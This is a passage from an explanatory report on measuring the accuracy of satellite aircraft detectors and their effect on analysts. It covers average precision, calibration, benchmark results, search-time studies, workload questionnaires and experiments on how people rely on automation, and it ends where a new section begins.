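Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it. At each level of recall, evaluators commonly take the best precision that the detector reaches at that recall or beyond. Here that is 100% up to a recall of 40%, then 75% up to 60%, then 67% up to 80%. It is zero after that, because the fifth aircraft never gets a box:

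AP = 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68

The AP of 0.68 measures how well the model ranks real aircraft above everything else, which is useful for choosing between models. It is not the chance that a flag is right, and it stays the same whatever minimum score the software requires to show a box. If the software hides boxes that score below 0.75, the analyst sees three flags, two of them correct, and three aircraft have no flag. If it hides boxes below 0.35, the analyst sees all six boxes and only one aircraft has no flag.

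The names of these scores are confusing. AP50 is average precision with an IoU limit of 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) can be an average over object classes, over ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, or over both, so two mAP figures from different papers may not be comparable. Another common score, F1, describes a single threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 weights precision and recall equally. An aircraft detector with 87% precision and 78% recall has the same F1 as one with 78% precision and 87% recall, but the first misses 22 of every 100 aircraft and the second misses 13.

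### Right about the airfield, wrong about the aircraft

The same output can look excellent or poor depending on the unit that the evaluator scores. Suppose a detector examines five airfields.

| Airfield | Aircraft | Flags | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Error in the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
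| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 40 | 23 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

The detector correctly identifies whether any aircraft are present at each of the five airfields. Its counts are also good, with a mean absolute error of 0.4 aircraft per airfield. But 17 of its 40 flags are wrong and 17 of the 40 aircraft have no flag, so precision and recall are both 57.5%. The detector might be useful for following activity at these airfields from month to month, but not for reporting what is parked in front of a particular hangar. Even the counts would become less accurate if a snowfall added false alarms.

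For searches over large areas, evaluators can report false alarms per square kilometre, since empty ground has no natural unit to count. A detector with 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre would produce about three on a 10 km² airfield and 3,000 in 10,000 km² of desert, regardless of how many aircraft are present. The rate will differ between tarmac and desert, so testers have to measure it on the kind of ground that analysts will search, including ground with no aircraft.

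### RarePlanes and its first results

Aircraft detection illustrates how these choices affect published results. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) released 253 scenes from the commercial satellite WorldView-3, with pixels of 0.31 to 0.39 metres. The scenes cover 112 locations in 22 countries and contain about 14,700 aircraft. The dataset also includes 50,000 simulated images with about 630,000 aircraft. Labellers marked the nose, tail and wingtips of each real aircraft, and specialists added details such as wing shape, number of engines and one of seven roles, from small civil transport to military bomber.

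The researchers trained Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, to find aircraft of any kind and, separately, to sort civil aircraft into three sizes. They tested it on real images.

| Training images | Any aircraft, AP50 | Any aircraft, average over ten IoU limits | Civil aircraft by size, AP50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 96.8 | 73.3 | 92.2 |
| Artificial | 87.0 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| Artificial, then about 10% of the real ones | 95.3 | 69.2 | 89.2 |

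The difference between 96.8 and 73.3 comes entirely from how well the boxes fit. Shermeyer and colleagues thought AP50 might be the more informative figure because they cared more about counting aircraft than outlining them. The model trained only on artificial images sometimes mistook snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles for aircraft.

In 2020, an aircraft detector scored an AP50 of 96.8 on a test that was easier than an analyst's work in two ways. The researchers cut the scenes into small tiles and kept only those with at least one aircraft, so the test could not measure false alarms on tiles without aircraft. The same airfield could also appear in both the training and test images, on different dates.

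Identifying an aircraft's role is harder than detecting the aircraft. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared eleven detectors on all seven RarePlanes roles, and the best, a Swin Transformer, reached an AP50 of 73.7 and an F1 of 81.7. In RarePlanes, the bomber is the rarest role and the small civil transport the most common, according to *Aerial Image Object Detection With Vision Transformer Detector (ViTDet)* (2023). An average over classes gives each role equal weight, so a model could do well on most aircraft and still have a mediocre average.

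Another of the eleven detectors, CO-DETR, had a recall of 97.6% but an AP50 of only 68.0. Its output included a correct box for nearly every aircraft, but too many wrong boxes had high scores. An analyst who set a very low threshold would miss almost no aircraft but would have many wrong boxes to delete.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work uses DOTA, a collection of aerial and satellite images with classes such as planes, ships, vehicles and bridges. I expect the best average an analyst will see quoted to be around 80. *PKINet-v2* (2026) reports 80.7 on the first version of DOTA, and *LOGOS* (2026), whose detector also takes text prompts, reports 81.3.

 

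Plane scores have barely changed in that time. SCRDet, a detector from 2019, scored 90.0 on planes in the *PKINet-v2* comparison, and the best plane score in *GTR*'s (2026) per-class results is 89.5. SCRDet averaged only 72.6 over all classes, and the largest gains since then have been on vehicles and ships. The *PKINet-v2* model that averages 80.7 scores 86.1 on large vehicles, compared with SCRDet's 60.3.

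Changing the labels can affect measured accuracy more than changing the detector. DOTA version 1.5 has the same images as version 1.0, according to *ReDiffDet* (2026), but its labellers also marked objects smaller than ten pixels and added a class for container cranes. This raised the number of labelled objects from 188,282 to 403,318. One *PKINet-v2* model, trained separately on each version, scores 89.5 on planes with the old labels and 80.4 with the new ones. An analyst who saw only the first score would overestimate how well the detector finds very small aircraft.

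Large and varied training data seem to reduce the loss of accuracy on images from unfamiliar collections, at least on public benchmarks. Yang and colleagues recently trained a detector on 174,488 images with 2.56 million boxes, including 45 types of aircraft. They then tested it without further training on nine other benchmarks, some of them for aircraft. It averaged 80.6, against 75.5 for the strongest rival, even though the rivals had trained on those benchmarks. Three of the nine benchmarks came from sources that had also supplied training images, though not the same ones.

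### Detectors that take instructions in words

Vision-language models connect images with text, so a user can ask for "a helicopter with folded rotors" without first collecting labelled examples. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five such detectors trained mainly on ground-level photographs. The test set contained 3,592 aerial images with 86,558 objects in 80 categories. The best model, OWLv2, correctly detected 21,408 objects, about a quarter of the total, and raised 47,058 false alarms.

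Much of the difficulty came from the list of category names given to the model. Another model, Grounding DINO, found 218 objects when given all 80 category names and up to 3,409 when given only the names of things in each image. The second figure is a best case, because an analyst can shorten the list but can't know in advance exactly what an image contains, and it is still only 4% of the objects.

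Models adapted to overhead images do better. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) describes a detector that takes both words and example pictures as input. It reached an AP50 of 83.6 on DIOR, which covers common object types, but an mAP of only 24.1 on the 80 categories that Tsourveloudis used.

General-purpose models are also catching up with specialised ones. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models matched or beat remote-sensing models on several tasks without special training, though both kinds were weak on fine detail and spatial relations. They also warned that some benchmark images may have been in the models' training data. In *OpenFlyV2* (2026), models had to locate targets in drone images from a one-sentence description. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly located 61.6% of them, and a much smaller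 specialised model located 67.1%. The target in such tests is usually present in the image, so the results don't show how often a model would report an aircraft on an empty runway.

### Reading a supplier's specification

Analysts who buy detections may have only the supplier's accuracy figures. Planet, a satellite company, sells a feed of aircraft detections from images with 3.7-metre pixels. The feed covers aircraft at least 20 metres long or wide, the smallest of which are only five or six pixels across. Planet reports a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.82 on a "globally distributed test set".

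For every 100 large aircraft, those figures imply about 90 flags, of which 78 are correct and 12 are false alarms, and 22 aircraft with no flag. Raw counts will therefore tend to be about 10% too low. An analyst can correct for this:

estimated aircraft = flags × precision / recall

With 45 flags, the estimate is 45 × 0.87 / 0.78, or about 50 aircraft. This method works better for a total over many airfields than for one airfield on one morning, where the error rates may be very different from the average.

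Because of the size limit, a blank result does not rule out smaller aircraft. An F-16 fighter is about 15 metres long, so the detector could miss an apron full of them and still perform as Planet promises.

Planet says its experts made the training labels by marking aircraft on sharper images taken within three minutes of the coarser ones, then transferring the marks. This is a good way to identify a five-pixel smudge. But the specification has no separate figures for regions, seasons, cloud or aircraft types. It also leaves out the size of the test set, the share of test images without aircraft, the overlap rule and the threshold behind the two headline figures. Converting 0.87 into false alarms per square kilometre would require the area tested and the number of aircraft in it, which are also missing.

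Each detection comes with a confidence score, the cloud cover, the sun angle and the model version. An analyst who checks detections can use these fields to see when the feed is least accurate. Planet describes the score as the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, but publishes nothing about whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the detection is correct.

### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

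To test calibration, an evaluator sorts checked flags into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its flags that are correct. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average score. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones fall below it. The table shows 200 flags from an imaginary detector.

| Average score | Flags | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
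| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 0.7 | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 5 points |

An analyst who trusts the scores in the top bin could make a bad decision. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a check, as assumed earlier, an analyst should accept a flag without checking only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. A score of 0.9 is above that threshold, but only 70% of the flags in this bin were right. Accepting all 100 would put 30 false alarms in the report. With a sample of this size, the true share is probably between 60% and 78%, so checking is still the better choice.

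Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of flags:

ECE = (100/200 × 0.20) + (60/200 × 0.05) + (40/200 × 0.05) = 0.125

*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes two alternatives. Maximum calibration error, here 0.20, is the largest gap in any bin. Average calibration error, here 0.10, is the mean gap with every bin weighted equally, so bins with many detections don't dominate the result.

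A bin can also hide differences between objects. Suppose the 100 flags near 0.9 are 50 on large aircraft, 48 of them correct, and 50 on small aircraft, 22 of them correct. The scores are slightly too low for large aircraft (96% correct) and far too high for small ones (44%). *From Black-box to White-box* (2021) explains detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which sorts flags by features such as the position and size of the box as well as by score. Splitting this bin by size raises its average gap from 0.20 to 0.26.

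Overconfidence is common in deep networks, according to the research that *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) reviews. The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which pulls all scores towards 0.5 (or pushes them away) by a single number, T. For a detector that gives each flag one score s, the new score is

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(s / (1 − s))

Setting T to 2.6 lowers 0.9 to 0.70, which matches the accuracy of the top bin. It lowers 0.7 to 0.58, which is too low because 65% of those flags are correct, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The ECE falls from 0.125 to about 0.03. In practice, engineers choose the T that best fits all the flags in a separate set of labelled images, as *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) describes.

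Temperature scaling makes a detector's confidence scores better reflect how often it confuses a fuel truck with an aircraft. It doesn't change the order of the detections, so average precision stays the same and the analyst is no better able to tell the two apart. A single temperature may also be too crude for a detector. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) describes methods that also adjust the score according to the bounding box.

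The base rate affects the meaning of confidence scores as well as plain flags. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a tile holds an aircraft on airfields where 30% of tiles do, the same score would mean only about a 17% chance in an area where 1% of tiles do.

Blanks are a harder problem. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that ordinary detectors give no probability that a region is empty, so engineers have nothing to recalibrate. Its experiments used confidence scores as a substitute. A two-parameter adjustment cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one fixed size, but the error was about as bad as before for regions of other sizes. An analyst therefore has to judge a blank from the detector's recall and the base rate.

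### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

A test measures a detector's accuracy only on images like those in the test. Shermeyer and colleagues noted that models trained in one place often do poorly in another. They chose most of the airfields in RarePlanes at random from mapped aerodromes in the United States and Europe, and snow appears in only 9% of the scenes. Results on RarePlanes therefore give little idea of how well a detector would do on a snow-covered base in Siberia, or on aircraft hidden under nets or replaced with decoys. Accuracy reported from military use is better evidence for those cases.

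Different sensors and image sources can change results just as much. In Tsourveloudis's test, OWLv2 had an F1 of 0.53 on images from DIOR and 0.12 on images from FAIR1M, another satellite collection. Part of that difference may come from the categories, since some datasets divide ships or vehicles into much finer types than others.

Background clutter mostly causes false alarms. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPEANet* that the repeated edges of roofs, roads and coastlines can produce strong responses in a network where there is no target. A network can also miss a small object if its early stages shrink the image and erase the object's faint outline before later stages can use it.

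People and detectors find different images difficult. In *Investigations Into Image Interpretability For Machine Learning*, a briefing from the US research organisation MITRE, Taylor, Noboa and colleagues (2023) warned that the interpretability scale used for human analysts does not measure image quality for machines. In their work on overhead images of cars, clutter affected the detector's false alarms but had almost no correlation with people's ability to identify the targets. So an analyst's check is probably most valuable in cluttered scenes, because the analyst can often see what confused the detector. It is probably less valuable for partly hidden objects, because both the analyst and the detector have less to see.

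Detectors are less accurate on rare types because they have fewer examples to learn from. Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites*, trained a detector on a dataset with four times as many military aircraft as helicopters. Its F1 for helicopters was 0.68. Adding artificial helicopter images raised that to 0.81, while the average precision over all classes rose only from 77.9% to 82.2%. Someone who followed only the overall figure would have missed most of the problem with helicopters and most of the later improvement.

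The labels can also be uncertain. Taylor and colleagues' detector had a recall of 79.6% on a test set with 167 cars. When they counted only the 145 cars that were certainly visible, recall rose to 91.7%. Both percentages correspond to about 133 cars found. The higher figure is a fairer measure of the detector, but the lower one is more useful to an analyst if the partly hidden cars matter. Labels can be incomplete as well. Yang and colleagues added 1.48 million boxes to their source collections, mostly for categories or objects that the original labellers had not intended to mark. A correct detection of one of those objects would have counted as an error under the original labels.

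### Figures for a single decision

Most published scores help engineers choose between models, and only a few help an analyst with the flag on the screen.

| Measure | Use to an analyst |
| --- | --- |
| Score calibrated in similar conditions | Gives the chance that this flag is right |
| Precision in similar conditions | Gives the same chance more roughly, when scores are missing or unreliable |
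| Recall in similar conditions | Helps to judge a blank, together with the base rate |
| False alarms per square kilometre | Shows how many flags a search will produce, and how far to trust them if the number of aircraft is roughly known |
| Count error | Shows how far to trust a total, but not any one flag |
| AP, mAP and F1 | Help to choose a detector |
| IoU | Matters if the exact position or size of the object does |

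Suppose an analyst searches 100 km² likely to contain two aircraft, using a detector with 90% recall and 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre. She can expect 1.8 correct flags and 30 false ones. Before she looks at the scores, each flag therefore has about a 6% chance of being right, which she could not have worked out from the model's average precision (AP).

Accuracy figures for similar conditions are hard to find because suppliers rarely publish them for one region in one season. Analysts can collect their own by recording the result of each check along with the snow, cloud, sensor and model version. Estimates from small samples are very imprecise. If 12 of 20 flags on snow-covered airfields are correct, the true precision could plausibly be between 39% and 78%, whereas 120 correct out of 200 would narrow that to between 53% and 67%. Analysts should also search randomly chosen areas where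 the model flagged nothing, since a record of checked flags contains no misses. When the model version changes, they need to start a new record or at least test whether the old figures still hold.

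## How search time and workload are measured

A detector with good precision and recall may still save an analyst no time. The saving depends on how long the analyst takes to check each flag and how much of the unflagged image they still search. Researchers measure search time and workload by timing searches, counting the images left to review, tracking eye movements and asking people how hard they worked.

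### Time per image and area per hour

Time per image runs from when an image appears to when the viewer decides. It depends on what is in the image and what the viewer expects to find. In *Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024), online workers looked for a person in each of more than 5,000 drone photographs. The researchers estimated from the response times that someone watching video from a drone at 30 metres would need 18 seconds to scan 2,500 square metres. But the workers knew that every photograph contained a person, so they could stop as soon as they found one. An analyst looking at an empty runway has to decide when to stop looking, which may take much longer.

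At 18 seconds each, the online workers searched half a square kilometre per hour. Students who searched satellite images for missile sites, in a study described below, covered about 1,565 square kilometres per hour. Pixel size explains most of the difference. The drone images had pixels of 1.3 centimetres, so the online workers searched about 860,000 pixels a second. The students searched about 435,000, assuming one-metre pixels in the satellite images. Area per hour therefore means little without the pixel size and the size of the target.

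Search time also varies with the area searched. The same students averaged 11.3 hours on one area of about 11,000 square kilometres and 5.1 hours on another of almost the same size. The slower area was first on the list, so practice may explain part of the difference.

### Faster searches find less

Search times should also be reported with recall, as an experiment on an invasive tree in Hawaii shows. *Comparing Interpretation of High-Resolution Aerial Imagery by Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) tested 38 people with professional experience identifying miconia, a large-leaved tree spreading through Hawaiian forests. Drone images scrolled past a small window at one of three fixed speeds, and the participants clicked on every patch of miconia they saw. The researchers also ran a neural network on the same six images.

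| Searcher | Time each spot stayed on screen | Patches found | Share of marks that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, 100 pixels per second | 5 seconds | 74% | 7.4% |
| People, 200 pixels per second | 2.5 seconds | 60% | 12.0% |
| People, 300 pixels per second | 1.7 seconds | 50% | 18.6% |
| Network | Not applicable | 83% | 9.9% |

Tripling the scroll speed cut the time by two-thirds, but people missed half the patches instead of a quarter, and more of their marks were wrong. The network took less than five seconds for a whole image, over 32 times faster than people at the fastest scroll speed. At the slowest speed, people had a slightly smaller share of wrong marks than the network.

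People found large patches more easily than single leaves, but size did not significantly affect how well the network found them. This suggests that a network could help most with small targets, at least when it has trained on similar ground. This network had trained on other images from the same three sites.

The participants knew their target well, which makes them closer to working analysts than most students are. But they couldn't stop, zoom or go back, and each session lasted at most ten minutes to prevent fatigue. The researchers estimated that people would match the network's recall at 78 pixels per second, slower than any speed they tested. Nobody searched with the network's marks on screen, so the experiment compares people against the network and doesn't show how well the two would work together.

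The researchers also estimated that building the network cost $15,000 for computers and labelling, including about 240 hours of labelling. At equal recall, the network was cheaper than people only for surveys larger than about 617 hectares. An analyst who needs to search one small area once might do better without a detector.

### Sixty hours against 42 minutes

The best-known timing result for satellite images comes from a University of Missouri study, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017). It compared two ways of searching nearly 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for these sites. In one, three students searched the images unaided. In the other, a neural network examined 19.7 million overlapping squares of ground, and software merged neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate sites. Four other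 people then viewed the candidates one at a time and pressed a key to accept or reject each.

| | Unaided search | Review of the network's candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searchers | 3 students with 500 to 900 hours of image work | 4 novices with none |
| Average time | 59.9 hours | 42.3 minutes |
| Recall | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Precision | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| F1 | 90.0% | 89.9% |

The "90% accuracy" in accounts of this study is the F1 score. Marcum and colleagues calculated that the aided search was 81 times faster, after adjusting for a small area the network did not process. Complete novices did as well as students with hundreds of hours of practice, but the two groups were different people, and none of them was a professional analyst.

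The 81-fold figure covers only human labour. People spent 42 minutes reviewing, a time that SpaceNews wrongly credited to the computer. The network took about 13 hours to scan the area on four graphics processors, after about 23 hours of preparation and training. With scanning included, the wait for an answer falls from 57 hours to just under 14, which is about four times faster. With training included as well, it is about 1.6 times faster. These totals leave out cutting up and loading the images, which took about eight hours for each of the ten areas. Training time matters less to an agency that searches the same region every week, and can spread it over many searches, than to an analyst who must find a new kind of target tonight.

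The average also does not show that some of the reviewing was poor. The novices spent about 1.2 seconds on each candidate, and one of them found only 11 of the 16 sites. Two reviewers with more experience, one of them an author of the study, took about as long on average and each found 15.

Nobody who used the candidate list found the sixteenth site. The network had detected it with a score of 99.999%, but no neighbouring square also scored highly, so the software discarded the detection as a stray. A reviewer of candidates could not have corrected that mistake, however careful they were. The study could count it as a miss because the site was on a public list, and all three unaided searchers had found it. The unaided searches also turned up two sites that were not on the public list. (The network had found these two as well.)

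Missile sites are also a favourable target because they are large (up to about 250 metres across in this dataset), they do not move, and many have a distinctive ring of launch pads. The network is also dated. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched the same region with a newer network and cut the candidates from about 2,100 to 354. They then ran detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles around each candidate, which left 55 candidates, including all 16 sites.

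At 1.2 seconds each, a person could review 55 candidates in about a minute, although nobody timed this. Another combination of detectors left only 26 candidates but missed one of the missile sites, and saving a reviewer about 35 seconds doesn't justify that. Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and reported the ones that did best in this region, so the same settings might miss more sites elsewhere.

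### When false alarms use up the time saved

The Missouri reviewers saved so much time because they could dismiss a false alarm at a glance. The adjusted time for the unaided search was 57.2 hours, so reviewing the 2,079 candidates would save no time if each took more than 99 seconds to check. If an analyst had to open an older image and spend two minutes on each candidate, the review would take 69 hours.

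Cannaday and colleagues calculated that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, because it has to judge millions of small squares. Reviewing 88,000 false alarms at 1.2 seconds each would take about 30 hours, while the Missouri students searched that much ground unaided in 6.4 hours. Merging neighbouring detections cut their number by 78% in the 2017 study. The same reduction here would shorten the review to nearly seven hours, about as long as searching unaided.

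Cannaday and colleagues also warned of "error fatigue", in which analysts who see many errors form a poor opinion of machine help. Besides taking up time, false alarms may then lead a tired or annoyed analyst to start dismissing correct flags.

The arithmetic changes again if the analyst also searches the areas with no flags. Suppose an unaided search of 100 square kilometres takes 100 minutes, checking each flag takes 20 seconds, and a quick look at the unflagged ground takes 50 minutes. Suppose also that the area contains two aircraft and the detector has a recall of 90%.

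| False alarms per square kilometre | Expected flags | Time to check flags only | Time to check flags and look at the blanks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 32 | 11 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 1 | 102 | 34 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 3 | 302 | 101 minutes | 151 minutes |

An analyst who checks only the areas flagged by the detector saves time as long as there are fewer than about three false alarms per square kilometre. The limit falls to about 1.5 if the analyst also looks at the unflagged areas. Much of the time that detectors appear to save comes from not searching those areas, which is sensible only where the target is rare.

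The time it takes to check a flag varies with what the display shows beside it, and people tend to respond faster when the model is more accurate. A supplier's estimate of the time a detector saves should therefore come from timing people as they check that detector's flags.

### Images left to review at a fixed recall

Engineers don't need to time analysts to estimate how much work a filter saves. They choose a recall, such as 95%, find the threshold that keeps 95% of the images containing the target, and count how many images remain. Holding every filter to the same recall makes the comparison fair, because a filter can't look better by throwing away more targets.

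Engineers have tested this on satellite images of seven kinds of object, including helicopters, tugboats and cement mixers. They gave the network only six real examples of each object, along with artificial images made from 3D models. With a target recall of 95%, the better versions of the network kept 94% to 97% of the images that contained the object and removed about half of those that did not. With a target of 80%, these versions removed more than 80% of the images without the object.

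If an analyst has 10,000 images, 100 of which show a helicopter, the stricter recall target would leave about 5,000 images to open and hide five of the helicopter images. The looser target would leave about 2,000 to open and hide 20. Which is better depends on how serious a miss would be, and the analyst has no sign of which images are missing in either case.

Halving the number of images may not halve the work, because the remaining images all contain something that resembles a helicopter and may each take longer than average to judge. The boxes drawn on them may not help much. At the threshold that kept 95% of the relevant images, fewer than 5% of the boxes were correct, and the engineers feared that analysts would turn the boxes off and come to distrust the filter too. They tried a stricter threshold for the boxes alone, with ten real examples of each object. About a quarter of the boxes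 were then correct, but more than half of the objects had no box. No analysts took part, so the test measured how many images the filter removed but not how much time this would save.

### Where people look

Eye tracking can show why someone missed a target. If they never looked at it, the search was incomplete, and more time or a flag might have helped. If they looked straight at it and moved on, they failed to recognise it, and a sharper image or more training might help more.

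Deza, Surana and Eckstein used this distinction in an experiment with 120 observers (*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, 2019). Each observer spent two 20-minute sessions searching computer-generated outdoor scenes for people carrying weapons. Each scene contained 20 people, up to three of them armed. In some sessions, a detector drew red boxes around people it classed as armed and blue boxes around those it classed as unarmed. The researchers asked observers to get through as many images as possible while still searching well.

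The researchers divided the observers into a stronger group, whose hit rate in the first session was above the detector's, and a weaker group, whose hit rate was below it. The detector shortened viewing time only for the weaker group. With the detector's boxes on screen, the weaker observers spent about 9 seconds on each image and the stronger ones about 14.

| | Sensitivity (d′) without the detector | Sensitivity (d′) with the detector |
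| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger observers | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Weaker observers | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| Detector alone | | 2.78 |

Both groups raised fewer false alarms with the detector. But the weaker observers still did worse with its help than the detector did alone, so in this task they would have done better to accept its answers. The increases in d′ are tentative, because the researchers found no significant difference between second sessions with and without the detector. The stronger group predictably beat the detector, since the researchers had picked its members for doing so in the first session.

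With the boxes on screen, observers typically looked at an armed person by the third spot their eyes rested on, but the share of armed people they never looked at did not fall significantly. Boxes can guide someone to one target quickly without making the rest of the search more thorough. This is a reason to measure how well imagery analysts cover unflagged areas separately from how long they take to find the first target. The detector in this experiment never put a box on empty ground, so the viewing times don't include the time analysts spend checking false detections, such as rocks and roof edges.

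Eye trackers record where the eyes point, but not whether the person recognised what was there, and people can notice some things without looking straight at them. Eye tracking also needs special equipment. Russell Bernal and colleagues used a cheaper substitute, a magnifying glass attached to the cursor. They recorded its position, zoom level and time spent in each place, and used the resulting maps to reject careless searches. This works only if people keep the cursor where they are looking. An analyst's software could keep a similar record of zooming and panning, which would at least show which unflagged areas the analyst had never opened.

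### A second task and the NASA-TLX

Two analysts may take the same time to search an image even though one finds it easy and the other can barely manage. To measure this difference, a researcher can add a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. An analyst who responds late or misses tones probably has little attention to spare from the search. Similarly, the student pilots in the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues had to divide their attention between the camera picture and the gauges. However, the tones also take attention away from the search. Some people will favor the search and others the tones, so the researcher has to score both tasks.

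Questionnaires are easier to use. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate it on six scales:

- Mental demand, such as thinking, remembering and searching
- Physical demand
- Temporal demand, or time pressure
- Performance, or how well they think they did
- Effort, or how hard they had to work
- Frustration, which includes stress and annoyance

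Each scale usually runs from 0 to 100, and a high number always means more workload, so a high performance rating means that the person thinks they did badly. Suppose an analyst gives ratings of 70, 10, 60, 30, 65 and 35, in the order of the list. The simple average is 45. In the original method, the analyst also compares the scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and says which of the two mattered more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1, the score is

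(5 × 70 + 0 × 10 + 4 × 60 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 65 + 1 × 35) / 15 = 59

The same answers thus give 45 by one method and 59 by the other, so scores from two studies can be compared only if both used the same method. Analysts also give the ratings from memory of how the work felt. Only the performance scale concerns the quality of the result, and analysts who have missed an aircraft usually rate their performance without knowing about the miss.

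In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues had seven people monitor a simulated disaster-response drone mission for about five minutes with and without an AI assistant that interpreted events and suggested what to do. The participants gave ratings from 1 to 5 on three of the six scales.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
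| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| Effort | 2.43 | 1.43 |
| Frustration | 2.86 | 1.86 |

The seven participants also gave the assistant 4.64 out of 5 for trust. Saha and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and advise caution. The sample is very small, all the participants had played games that need fast keyboard work, and following a mission on a screen differs from searching an image. The ratings suggest that the assistant made the task feel easier, but they can't show whether people did it better, because the researchers left out the performance scale and did not measure accuracy or how often people checked the assistant.

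### Less effort or less checking

Reported workload can fall because the detector did some of the analyst's work or because the analyst skipped some of it. Suppose a detector raises 40 flags, eight of them false, and a careful check takes 30 seconds and is always correct. One analyst checks all 40 in 20 minutes and removes all eight false alarms. Another checks ten at random in five minutes and accepts the rest, which removes two false alarms on average and leaves six in the report.

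The second analyst would probably report less mental demand, effort and time pressure. Both might say they had performed well, since nothing on the screen reveals the six errors. An evaluator who had only the questionnaire answers and the review times would judge the careless review to be the better one.

Checking fewer flags can be reasonable, because the skipped flags may all come from clear images in which the detector is almost never wrong. To find out whether it is, an evaluator can record which flags people open, and can plant errors by adding false flags and removing correct ones where the right answer is known. If workload falls and people still catch as many planted errors, the detector has saved them effort. If they catch fewer, at least part of the apparent saving came from skipping checks that were needed.

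## Experiments on how people handle a detector's errors

Psychologists who study reliance on automation also plant errors in a mock detector's output and count how many of them people catch. The participants are usually students or online workers, and the targets range from camouflaged soldiers to the letter T.

### Soldiers in photographs

In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues described an experiment in which students looked for a soldier in about 200 photographs of Fort Sill, a US Army base. Each photograph stayed on screen for about three-quarters of a second, and about half contained one soldier in camouflage. A mock detector then displayed "present" or "absent" before the students gave their own answers. The students knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group.

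The students were wrong 27% of the time when the detector was wrong, and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people were more prone to over-reliance than to under-reliance. Counting the errors gives a different picture for a good detector. If the two rates applied to all the groups, a student with the 90% detector would accept about 5 of its 20 wrong verdicts and reject about 23 of its 180 correct ones. That makes more errors than the detector made alone. With the 60% detector, the student would accept about 22 wrong verdicts and reject about 16 correct ones. (The researchers worked out the rates from confidence ratings, so these counts are approximate.)

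In a second set of experiments, the detector's verdict appeared only after the students had recorded their own. At the end, the students chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had just learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In one of the experiments, 23% explained their choice by saying that they trusted the detector less than themselves, much as Lee and Moray's theory would predict. But the choice cost them little, since a student who was right 80% of the time would have earned only 50 cents more, on average, by choosing the answers of a detector that was right 90% of the time.

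Dzindolet and colleagues thought the timing explained the reversal. People who see a verdict first may adopt it to save effort, while people who have already committed to an answer tend to stick to it. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in what they measured, with one set recording decisions about single photographs and the other a single bet on overall performance. An analyst who opens an image with the boxes already drawn is closer to the experiments on single photographs.

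Three further studies with the same kind of photographs tested what happens when people know why a detector fails. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Students who knew why it might err did not lose trust this way, and they relied on it more, even when it did not deserve the trust. An analyst who learns that a detector confuses fuel trucks with aircraft should become more suspicious of flags near the fuel store and keep the same opinion of the rest. The students seem to have taken the explanation as an excuse for the detector's errors in general.

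### A T among Ls

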